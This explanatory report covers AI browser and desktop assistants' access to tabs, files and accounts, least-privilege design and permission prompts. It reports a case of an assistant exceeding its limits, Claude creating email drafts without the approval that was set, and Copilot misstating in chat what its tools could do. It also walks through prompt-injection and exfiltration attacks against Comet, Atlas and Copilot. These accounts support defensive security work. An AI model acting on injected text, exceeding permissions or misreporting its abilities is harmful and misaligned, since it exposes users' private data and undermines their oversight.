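# Letting AI assistants read open tabs and files: the risks of broad access, least-privilege design and how users understand permission prompts

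## What does a user hand over when an assistant may read tabs or files?

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Many now run inside the browser or on the user's computer, where they can read what the user has open. Some can also click, type and send messages, and an assistant that carries out such steps by itself is an agent. Open content is the material within the user's reach at a given moment (browser tabs, documents, folders, signed-in accounts), and a grant is permission to read or use part of it. Google's Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge all work under grants, though the extent differs by product.

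What a grant exposes depends on how content reaches the model, and on how browsers kept websites apart before assistants arrived.

### How pages and files reach the model

A language model works from its context, the text and images that the software around it supplies for each answer. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, calls this software the harness. When a user asks about an open page, the harness fetches the page's content and sends it to the model with the user's question and the developer's instructions. The model returns an answer or a proposed action, such as a click on a numbered element, and the harness performs any action in the browser.

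The content can reach the model in several forms. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to recognise web agents, sorts them by what they read. Some take text from the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal structure of everything on the page. Others use the accessibility tree, a more compact description of buttons, links, headings and text boxes that browsers build for screen readers. A third group works from screenshots. The same permission can expose more through the DOM than through a screenshot, because a screenshot holds only what the window displays, while the DOM can also hold text that the page hides. For files, the harness extracts the text of a document or spreadsheet and puts all or part of it into the context.

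In Firefox, users can see what the browser sends to the model when they ask for a page summary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser assistants in January and February 2026. When they pressed "Summarize page" in Firefox's AI mode, the browser wrote a single message into the chat and sent it to the model. The message contained the tab's title, the text of the page, and then a request for a short summary with headings and bullet points. When a model runs on its provider's servers, as the large commercial ones do, letting it read a page means sending the page to that provider.

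### Why the model cannot reliably tell content from instructions

Conventional software can be built to keep commands and data separate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, illustrates this with SQL, the language of database queries. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL into web forms, and badly built sites ran them. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database receives the command and the visitor's entry separately and never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

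Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. It can make the assistant send a user's data to someone the user did not choose, which is called exfiltration.

Developers label the parts of a context with markers that separate the user's words from a web page's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) traced the weakness to how models internally identify the source of a text, which depends more on the text's style than on its label.

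Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that the weakness has no complete cure inside such a model. Their argument begins with the embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "write" gets the same numbers whether it stands in the developer's instructions or on a stranger's web page. Now suppose a detector has to decide, from the numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that both are equally common. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

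½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sources look identical) to 1 (they never overlap). At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector still errs one time in twenty. Untrusted text also feeds into the same computation that decides whether to use a tool or refuse a request. From these facts, and from the finite reach of any training, Pant and colleagues conclude that no safeguard inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that a mere change in how a text is encoded will never change such a decision.

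The theorem rules out a guarantee against attacks, but it doesn't give the rate at which they succeed, and a well-trained model may resist most of them. The proof also assumes, plausibly, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. The theorem does not cover three kinds of design: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard blocks that prevent one from influencing the other, and an external program that decides which actions to allow. A limit on what the assistant can access is a design of the third kind, because it holds however the model interprets the page.

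### What a signed-in tab reveals

A bank's account page can have the same web address for every customer but show each one different content. When a user signs in, the site stores a short piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser, which sends it back with each later request to that site. The site uses the cookie to decide which private page to send. Someone who opens the same address in a browser without the cookie gets a sign-in form. During a signed-in session, the site treats requests from that browser as coming from the user, so whoever controls the browser can see the user's private pages.

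An assistant with a list of web addresses would learn where someone banks and which clinic they attend, and one that reads the open tabs would also see the balance and the test results. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that all seven assistants they tested see the personal version of a page shown to a logged-in user, although one mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser first had to be switched to its "logged in" state. The experiments could not establish whether the assistants read the page as already loaded or fetched it again with the user's cookies, but the user's exposure is the same either way.

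Browsers protect signed-in sessions from other websites through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, site name and port (a number that identifies a service on the server). W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of a page from http://example.com, which cannot read one from https://example.com because the protocol and port differ. CS 161's textbook chapter *Same-Origin Policy* explains that the rule stops a malicious site in one tab from reading the user's Gmail in another or sending mail under the user's name.

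An assistant, like the user, can read across this barrier. To compare two websites, it has to read both, which neither site's own code is allowed to do. Once text from several origins is in the same context, the browser no longer keeps it separate. As Iqbal explains, converting a page into text or an image erases the boundaries between origins, and the model has no reliable way to restore them. Origins can also mix within a single tab. Iqbal reports that third parties, such as advertisers and embedded services, appear on 92% of web pages, and that the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them.

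### An invented example: twelve tabs and two hotels

In an invented example, a user planning a trip has twelve tabs open: webmail, a bank, a health portal, two hotel pages, a work document, a calendar, a shopping basket, a map, a news article, a forum thread and a recipe. The user asks the assistant to compare the two hotels.

Any access a user grants can be described by which content it covers, which operations it allows, how long it lasts and where the content may go. Computer security researchers had terms for most of this long before AI assistants. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, separates permission to read from permission to write and defines revoking as taking away access already given. It also defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while "ensuring that the program cannot release the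 information".

The hotel comparison needs little on any of the four counts. The assistant needs read-only access to two pages for a few minutes. The content goes to the assistant's provider, and the answer comes back to the user. The table below compares the usual forms of grant with that need. Details vary by product, and the last column assumes the model runs on the provider's servers.

| Form of grant | Which content | Which operations | How long | Where content may go |
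|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page | The page in the current tab, often including parts out of view | Usually reading | One question or one chat | The provider, and often a saved chat history |
| Selected tabs | The tabs the user picks | Reading; for an agent, also clicking and typing | Until the chat ends or the user removes a tab | The provider; for an agent, also the other selected sites |
| All tabs | Every open tab, including tabs opened later | Usually reading | Until the user changes the setting | The provider, potentially in every new chat |
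| All sites, through a browser extension | Any page the browser can load, signed-in pages included | Reading, screenshots, clicking, typing | Until the user removes or restricts the extension | The provider, and any site where the agent can type |
| A folder | Every file in it, usually including files added later | Reading; sometimes changing or deleting | One session, or until the user withdraws it | The provider, and any outlet the agent has besides the folder |
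| An account connected through OAuth | Whatever the service holds within the approved limits, open or not | Reading; sometimes editing or sending | Until the authorisation expires or the user revokes it | The provider; with permission to send, other people |

OAuth is the standard way to give one service access to an account on another. The user signs in at the mail or calendar service and approves a list of permissions, and the service then issues the assistant a token, a digital key limited to those permissions. With the token, the assistant needs neither the password nor an open tab. In the example, the assistant might see one screen of the inbox through the webmail tab, but it could read years of correspondence through a connected mail account.

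The hotel task needs two of the twelve open pages, so a one-page grant is too small and a selected-tabs grant fits. An all-tabs grant exposes all twelve, and the extension grant also covers every site the user visits afterwards. Security researchers would call these last two grants over-broad access, meaning access that covers more content, operations or time than the task needs.

These forms of access overlap in practice. Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome* says that Gemini receives the current tab by default in each new chat, and up to ten more if the user adds them. If a shared tab shows a Google document, though, Gemini may access the user's Workspace account and read the whole document, including parts the tab had not loaded. Sharing a tab can therefore also give Gemini some access to the account. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a group into which users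 drag the tabs they want Claude to work on together, but the extension holds browser-level permissions to read page text, take screenshots, click and type. The tab group therefore doesn't reliably show what the extension could technically reach.

### The confused deputy

Access to the ten spare tabs can do harm even when the assistant is honest and the user trusts it, as an accident from the early years of shared computing shows. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) recounts it as a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

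Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The operators had let the compiler write files in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

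This happened without a break-in. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but by Hardy's account it became wrong when the compiler received its extra right. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the operators, and could not show which it was using for a given file. It was a confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority for their own ends. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. Under this scheme, the customer would have needed to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and did not have one.

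In the hotel example, the assistant is the deputy. Its authority comes from the user and, under an all-tabs grant, extends to the bank, the health portal and the mail. The text on a hotel page comes from the hotel, its advertisers and perhaps its guests, who have no authority over those accounts. If the assistant treats some of that text as an instruction, it uses the user's access to do what a stranger wants. The same-origin policy does little to prevent this, because the request comes from the user's own browser. David C sees one difference from the Tymshare case that makes the problem worse: engineers could repair the compiler, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so the people who build with it have to plan for the remaining risk and limit the damage.

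### Least privilege

The older principle of least privilege limits that damage before anything goes wrong. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote the version that engineers still cite, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the journal page for a university computer security course.

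The page gives two reasons to limit a program's privileges. Doing so reduces the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. Neither reason assumes that the program is malicious, so both apply to an assistant whose maker means well but whose model can still make mistakes. A misled assistant that can read only the two hotel tabs could still give the user a bad comparison, but it could not pass on a test result because it would have no access to one.

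The same page contains a companion rule, fail-safe defaults, under which a system starts with no access and lists what it permits, instead of starting with full access and listing what it forbids. Google has tried something close to the second approach for its AI Mode. According to Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs*, a test version of Chrome had a setting that automatically shares relevant open tabs in every conversation, with a list of sites never to share. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what is permitted because mistakes are easier to notice. If a user picks tabs by hand and forgets one of the hotels, the answer covers only one hotel and the user notices at once. But a user who blocks the bank and the webmail and forgets the health portal still gets a good comparison of two hotels, and may never learn that the assistant could read the portal.

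## What can current assistants read once permission is given?

There is no common standard for how much of a browser an assistant can read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found wide differences among the seven browser assistants they tested in early 2026. Some could read other tabs or a password hidden behind dots, while others received little more than the text of the current page. Since then, OpenAI has retired one of the seven and put similar features into a Chrome extension, and Anthropic has given another a new side panel with automatic approval as the default.

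### How the researchers measured access

The seven were Brave's Leo, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas twice, once as an ordinary chat assistant and once in Agent Mode, in which it operated pages by itself.

The researchers built small test pages about a fictional Alice and put a different animal in each place they wanted to check. The main text of one page listed cats, and a frame inside it listed horses. A frame is a section of a page that loads a second page, as many advertisements do. A second tab listed koalas. Another page listed donkeys in an element the browser did not display, and fish far enough down that the user would have to scroll to see them. The researchers asked each assistant which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the assistant had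 read the frame. To test typed text, they entered one word in an ordinary text box and another in a password box, and asked what the boxes contained.

They recorded that an assistant could read something after a single success. After a failure, they tried at least three more times, each in a new chat, because the same assistant can answer the same question differently. A "yes" in the table below is therefore firm evidence of access, while a "no" is weaker evidence, since a different request might have worked.

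| Assistant | Frames from other origins | Tabs from other origins | Off-screen text | Hidden elements | Typed text | Masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | Yes | No | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes, if logged in |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes | No |
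| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes, without asking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

"If logged in" refers to a setting in Atlas that let Agent Mode use the user's signed-in sessions. The off-screen column covers only the main page.

### What the measurements show

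Every assistant read text that the user would have had to scroll to reach, so the model can receive more than the visible part of a page. The assistants cannot be ranked from strict to permissive across both frames and tabs. Copilot read tabs from any origin without asking but apparently received nothing from frames. Atlas in Agent Mode did the reverse. Comet could read a second tab only if it came from the same origin as the first.

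Brave, Gemini and Claude could read several tabs at once, but only if the user had explicitly included them in the request. In the example of the twelve tabs and two hotels, a user of any of these three would have had to add the second hotel's tab, and the assistant could not have read the bank or health portal tabs unless the user added them too. Copilot might have had access to all twelve tabs when answering a question about hotels.

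Permission for a single page can cover more than one website. Gemini, Claude, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode all read frames from other origins, so a user who shares one tab will often share material from several companies. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this access in Atlas's Agent Mode to show that one origin could steal data from another once the assistant had accepted instructions from a page.

Claude read all of a frame from the same origin as the page, but only the visible part of a frame from another origin, so the researchers inferred that it was reading the second kind from a screenshot. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could also report passwords typed into a page. A screenshot of a password box shows only dots, so both assistants must have read the passwords from the page's internal structure. They can therefore read a password that a user has typed, even before the user presses the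 sign-in button.

Assistants could also carry information from one tab to another through past chats. Atlas in ordinary mode said it could read only the active tab, and suggested that the user visit each tab in turn and describe it in the chat. When the researchers tried this, the information carried over, but Atlas sometimes attributed it to the wrong tab. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven of Alice's animals from earlier conversations and pages. An assistant that cannot open a second tab may therefore still have information it read there earlier. Most of the products saved their chats to the user's account.

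Claude, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode could also type into text boxes on request, although Comet would not fill in passwords. Claude could run its own code inside a page because Anthropic built it as an extension with access to every site, whereas the other vendors built their assistants into the browser itself.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

A "no" in the table can mean that the software around the model never sends it the content, so the assistant cannot read it, or that the model receives the content but declines to use it because of its training. The two look the same to the user, but an attacker who finds the right wording can overcome a trained refusal, not a limit in the software.

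Firefox was the clear case. The researchers could see in the chat that the message to the model contained the main page's text but nothing from the frame, so the model could not have reported the horses, whatever its instructions.

Copilot was harder to judge. When asked about frames, it replied that nothing in the content it had retrieved suggested any. Its replies were consistent, which made a software limit likely, but a model's account of its own inputs is not reliable evidence. Atlas's results in ordinary mode changed over time. It sometimes included text from a frame in its summaries in early trials, but never did in the official trials. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspected that the model's guardrails caused the restriction, but a software change between the two sets of trials would have produced the same results.

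Except in Firefox, the researchers had only the assistants' answers to go on, so they could not settle such cases. An assistant that truly cannot do something may also gain the ability later. Gemini could not enter text into a page when the experiments began, but it could when the researchers repeated the test after Google released its Auto Browse feature in late January.

### ChatGPT's move from Atlas into Chrome

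OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* for 9 July 2026 that the Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. Two rows of the table therefore describe a browser that no longer works. The desktop app could still have some of the same access, because OpenAI let Atlas users export their cookies and passwords to it.

OpenAI announced a Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent, on 7 May 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows*. On 30 July it announced that users of the ChatGPT extension could refer to their open tabs in a side panel. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* describes a test with four tabs open: a weather forecast, a museum, a pizza restaurant and a hiking guide. When asked for a Saturday plan, ChatGPT wrote one that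 drew on all four. At the end of August OpenAI extended support to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

The largest change came on 15 October. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's distinction between two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT can gather information from across the open tabs, and in Work it can also control them, including filling in forms, sending messages and downloading files. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks ChatGPT to look at all the open tabs, compare the contractors in them and draft an email to the most suitable one. That wording puts every open tab in scope, including those unrelated to contractors.

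Information can also move from the user's account into a page. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* that ChatGPT can fill in forms with details from past chats and connected plugins. A user who approves access to a dentist's registration form may think of it as permission to read the form, but ChatGPT has to write the user's details into the form to complete the task.

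OpenAI controls this access with permission prompts, which let the user allow or refuse an access or action. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the user gets a prompt by default before the agent interacts with each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. "Always allow" is a standing rule, a decision that also applies to later requests. It lasts until the user removes the site from an allowlist in the settings. A blocklist names the sites the agent should not use.

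Each prompt refers to the website's host, such as example.com, and does not distinguish public pages from private ones that require sign-in. Permission for a webmail site can therefore cover the whole mailbox. Users can also turn off website prompts altogether, a setting that OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Access to browsing history is more restricted, because users must approve each request and cannot make the approval permanent.

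The October version keeps the same basic structure. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's documentation for office IT staff, lists the choices as allowing access once, for one site or for all sites. Organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans can set site rules that their members cannot override. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that users withdraw a permission by opening the "Computer use" settings in the separate desktop app and selecting "Manage" next to Chrome.

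ChatGPT can also browse without the user's open tabs, through a built-in browser in its desktop app. This browser has its own cookies and sign-ins, separate from the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages, and the extension for tasks that need an existing signed-in session or open tabs. For the hotel comparison, ChatGPT could open the two public pages in the built-in browser without involving the webmail and bank tabs in Chrome. The separation depends on the user's habits, though, because the built-in browser also lets users sign in and can keep them signed in afterwards.

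### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic released its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and opened it to all paying customers that December, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. In September 2025, it added the tab group, which gives Claude access to several tabs at once.

The tab the user is looking at needs no such step. Anthropic writes that the side panel reads it "with no extra setup". This includes pages behind a login. In practice, a user who opens the panel on a bank statement gives it permission to read the statement, unless a separate rule applies to that site.

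Most of the permission settings concern what Claude does next. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- In "Manually approve", the user decides on each action. The newer side panel offers a choice between allowing everything on the website, allowing the action once, and denying it. The older panel presents a plan that lists the websites Claude will use, and the user approves the plan as a whole.
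- In "Automatically approve", Claude checks each action for signs of data theft or prompt injection, blocks those it judges unsafe and refers some to the user. It works as an automatic reviewer, a model that approves, blocks or escalates requests in the user's place. If it keeps blocking actions, the extension returns to asking about each step.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude neither pauses nor checks.

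The newer side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode. If the user changes the mode, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions, so someone who selects "Skip all approvals" for one tedious task will still be in that mode the next day.

Permission for a site can cover a single action or all future actions there. Permission for all future actions lasts until the user revokes it on the extension's settings page, which lists the approved sites and a history of permissions. Anthropic writes that even on an approved site, Claude requests approval before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The guide also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, which seems to conflict with its statement that Claude does not pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode. It does not explain whether software or the model's training enforces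 these exceptions, a question Roesner and Kohlbrenner also could not answer from outside.

Administrators of Team and Enterprise accounts can limit Claude to an allowlist of sites or keep it off those on a blocklist, regardless of what the individual user has approved. Anthropic also sets its own restrictions. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner described a safeguard that blocked the agent entirely from sensitive sites such as banks, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks permission before opening a financial site. Anthropic's restricted categories include adult sites and known piracy sites, though the company acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete.

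### Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge

Users control what Google's Gemini can read mainly by selecting tabs. Besides the current tab, it reads only the tabs they add. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results support this, but adding a tab also gives Gemini access to the frames embedded in it. With Chrome's experimental setting for sharing relevant tabs automatically, users would give permission once instead of choosing each tab.

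Copilot gave users no such choice in the tests. It read open tabs from different origins without requesting permission, and the conversation carried over when the user switched tabs. In other respects it was among the most limited of the seven, as it could not report what the user had typed and replied that it could not control elements on a page. It could therefore learn a great deal from the browser but had few ways to act on it there. Microsoft acknowledged the researchers' report before publication. The results cover only the versions of Copilot available that winter, and such findings can quickly become outdated, as Gemini's change during the study showed.

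### Folders, desktop apps and connected accounts

On the desktop, users usually grant access one folder at a time. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, can reach only the local folders that the user has connected, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. It can read, change and permanently delete files in those folders. It needs the user's approval for permanent deletion in every mode, but there is no similar prompt before it reads each file. Someone who connects a general documents folder to get one spreadsheet summarised also gives Cowork access to any tax returns stored there. Anthropic advises creating a dedicated working folder and keeping financial documents and credentials out of it.

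Cowork sessions run on Anthropic's servers and reach the folder on the user's computer through the Claude Desktop app. Any local file that Claude opens is therefore processed remotely, although the folder's location may suggest otherwise. For Pro and Max subscribers, new tasks started on the desktop have also run this way since 6 October 2026, while older tasks continue to run locally. Closing the desktop app suspends a cloud session's access to the folder but does not withdraw the permission.

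In Claude Desktop on third-party platforms, the user attaches folders to a session, and the agent can then read, create and modify files anywhere inside them. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes an allowlist that administrators can use to limit which folders employees may connect.

ChatGPT's Work mode can also use local files and desktop apps with the user's permission. Users choose the apps in the "Computer use" settings and can remove apps from the always-allowed list. On the Mac, users can press a key combination to send ChatGPT an Appshot, which contains the frontmost window and any text the app makes available. Computer History, another Mac feature, records activity in selected apps and websites over time so that ChatGPT can later find, for instance, the document someone was working on yesterday. It is off by default and omits screenshots and private browsing, and users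 can pause it or delete entries. Users choose each window they share in an Appshot, but they select apps and sites for Computer History once, before knowing what will appear in them.

In September 2026 OpenAI changed new connections to health records so that they follow the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. Under that setting, ChatGPT can consult connected health information whenever it is relevant without asking, but must ask before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to someone else. OpenAI justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to allow such use without being asked each time. That figure doesn't show that these users had in mind every later conversation in which their records might be relevant.

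### When the approved access and the effective access differ

Users grant a browser extension permission at two levels, which can differ greatly in scope. At installation, Chrome asks the user to accept permissions that, for the Codex extension, may include "read and change all your data on all websites". Later, the extension asks for access to one website at a time. OpenAI explains that the broad permissions let the extension operate the browser, but Codex still applies its own confirmations and lists before it uses a site.

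A user who has approved only a hotel's website has therefore given the agent a narrow permission and the extension a very wide one. Only the vendor's software enforces the narrow permission, so if its check fails, Chrome would still treat access to the bank's page as authorised. Removing the hotel from the allowlist changes only the vendor's rule, and the extension keeps the permission it received at installation. Uninstalling the extension removes both permissions. Without uninstalling it, organisations can use Chrome's own extension policy to block it from named sites, which Digital Matters recommends for payroll and payment systems.

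Other gaps arise when a rule covers only one of the ways an assistant can reach a page. OpenAI's site rules for organisations apply to the extension, but according to Digital Matters they do not apply when ChatGPT controls the browser through Computer Use, the feature that operates programs on the screen much as a person would. ChatGPT may therefore still be able to open a site that an administrator has blocked in the extension.

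Anthropic describes a similar difficulty with Claude's screen control. Claude requests permission for each application, but if it clicks a link in an approved app, the link opens even when the user has not approved the app that handles it. For example, a user might allow a notes app and refuse the browser, but a link in a note could still open a web page. Claude runs code in an isolated environment, but no such environment separates it from the contents of the screen.

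A setting can also fail on the route it was written for. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, Claude repeatedly created an email draft without approval after researchers had set that action to require it.

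## How can someone else exploit the assistant's access?

A stranger can steal data through someone else's assistant only if the assistant reads hostile content, has access to private data, and can send that data somewhere the stranger can collect it. If the assistant can't send data out, hostile content might still lead it to tell its user something false about a bank balance, but the stranger can't get the balance.

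Users have little control over hostile content, because almost any page can contain text from strangers in its reviews, comments or advertisements. The other two conditions depend largely on what access the user grants. In the example of the twelve tabs, access to the two hotel pages exposes nothing private, while access to all tabs exposes the mailbox, the bank and the health portal. If the assistant is an agent that can open web addresses and type into pages, broad access often provides the outlet as well, since the assistant can send data out through any site with a form.

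*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, divides an AI browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context (the conversation and the agent's working state), the outside servers that run the model, the individual websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It then identifies four ways that data moving between these zones can do harm.

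| Trail of Bits' name | Where the data starts | Where it ends up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | The wider internet | The chat context | The agent reads a stranger's web page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | A site the user visits | The chat context, then the provider's servers | The agent reads the user's mail |
| CTX_OUT | The chat context | The wider internet | The agent opens an address or fills in a form |
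| REV_CTX_IN | The chat context | A site the user visits, or the browser's own records | The agent signs the user in somewhere or adds to the browsing history |

To steal private data from a user's other sites, an attacker must get instructions into the chat (INJECTION), have the assistant bring the data into the chat (CTX_IN) and have it send the data out (CTX_OUT). Without CTX_IN, the attacker can steal only what is already in the chat. A different kind of harm is possible when the assistant can use content from the chat to act on websites (REV_CTX_IN). In one of the firm's tests, an agent asked to summarise a page silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. A user who did not notice might then have typed private information into it.

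### Theft through text on a page

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) reported an early case in Perplexity's Comet browser. In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post on which a stranger had left a comment. The assistant treated the comment as instructions. Without any further action by the user, the stranger obtained the user's email address and a one-time sign-in code, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

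Summarising a page requires only read access to that page for a few seconds. Comet could also open other sites, read the user's signed-in Gmail and post on Reddit under the user's name. The private content came from Gmail and got out through the reply box on Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs access to a user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

Both work at Brave, whose own assistant competes with Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability and released a first fix within two days of their report. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the problem appeared solved, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing after that showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

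Perplexity has closed other routes since. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, by the security company Varonis (last updated April 2026), describes an injection through a page's title that stopped working after an update during the research. Varonis also found that Comet turned off its agent tools when a user clicked a link carrying a ready-made request to the assistant, so the researchers could not trigger the tools that way. New routes have continued to appear, however. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

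Trail of Bits found similar weaknesses in several products, which it did not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure (agreeing with researchers on when to publish). In one test, the agent fetched private data from a service where the user was signed in and leaked it to an outside address. The browsers automatically sent the user's cookies with any request the agent made, so the private page did not have to be open in a tab. In another test, the agent worked out the user's location from personalised search results. A user who checks the open tabs for anything sensitive would miss both risks.

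Restricting access to one website does not always help. In a test on Instagram, Trail of Bits sent the user a hostile direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent leaked contact names and fragments of other messages. Instagram held both the hostile message and the private ones, and the agent could also send data out through its chat box. Webmail has the same weakness, because anyone who knows the address can send text to the inbox. In the hotel example, a user who grants access to the webmail tab alone, perhaps to find a booking confirmation, already lets the assistant read private emails alongside any hostile ones.

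The routes by which data can leave can also be hard to recognise. Trail of Bits found that it could get data out even when the agent could contact only approved sites, because the data can be included in the wording of an ordinary web search. The models' training also gave little protection; the firm wrote that "alignment was not a real obstacle in practice."

### The demonstration on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether an assistant could carry data between two origins on a single page. On Atlas in Agent Mode, they got a page to steal the contents of a frame embedded in it, and a frame to steal the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying on today's web. Embedded frames rarely hold secrets, because many sites do not let other pages embed their private content, or browsers load it without the user's cookies. But many ordinary pages embed advertisements,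 so a hostile advertisement on a webmail page could in principle have collected the user's mail.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's demonstration was limited because they did not try to develop sophisticated injections. In their basic test, the user asked the assistant to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Those three could read across origins and type into pages, so a working injection was the only condition missing for the attack. The pages also held only test data about the fictional Alice, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas.

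The experiment shows that when an agent has this much access, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. The browser worked as designed in every trial. The same access would let a hostile page submit a form on another site in the user's name, which the researchers call cross-origin action forgery.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe a risk that needs neither a prompt injection nor a way to send data out. Suppose a user visits a fake bank website and the assistant stores its contents in the chat history. Weeks later the user asks for the bank's telephone number, the assistant repeats the false one, and the user calls the criminals. They did not demonstrate this with a real phishing site, but they had seen Atlas attribute information to the wrong tab, the kind of error that would make this possible.

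The researchers notified all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. According to the University of Washington, they had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had not demonstrated a prompt injection attack from start to finish. That is accurate, but it doesn't address what would happen once someone else found a working injection. The researchers recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

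### Commands from a trusted website

In all the cases so far, the assistant read a stranger's text and mistook it for an instruction. An attacker can also send commands through the channel the vendor built for genuine ones.

In many browser assistants, the component that reads pages and performs actions accepts commands only from certain websites belonging to the vendor. Comet, for example, takes them from Perplexity's site. Varonis pointed out that this makes the vendor's website a single point of failure. If attackers can run their own code on the trusted site, the component will carry out their commands.

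Varonis tested what an attacker could do after such a break-in. On Comet, its researchers showed that the assistant's page-reading tool could retrieve a file from the user's computer. On Edge, they impersonated Copilot's website to capture the contents of a private code repository that the user was viewing. They could repeat the capture every few milliseconds and follow what the user was reading almost in real time. They described a similar attack on Atlas but did not carry it out.

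These tests simulated the first step. A real attacker would still need to find a flaw in a vendor's website or impersonate the site on the user's network. After that, the attacker could do more than the assistant does in the chat. When the researchers asked Copilot in the chat to open a website, it replied that it could not, but the browser opened the site when they called the underlying tool directly. Copilot had given Roesner and Kohlbrenner a similar answer about controlling pages, so the limited abilities they saw in their tests were partly due to the chat. Brave's Leo avoids this particular weakness because Brave loads the assistant's interface from files in the browser, not from a website.

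### Commands from another extension

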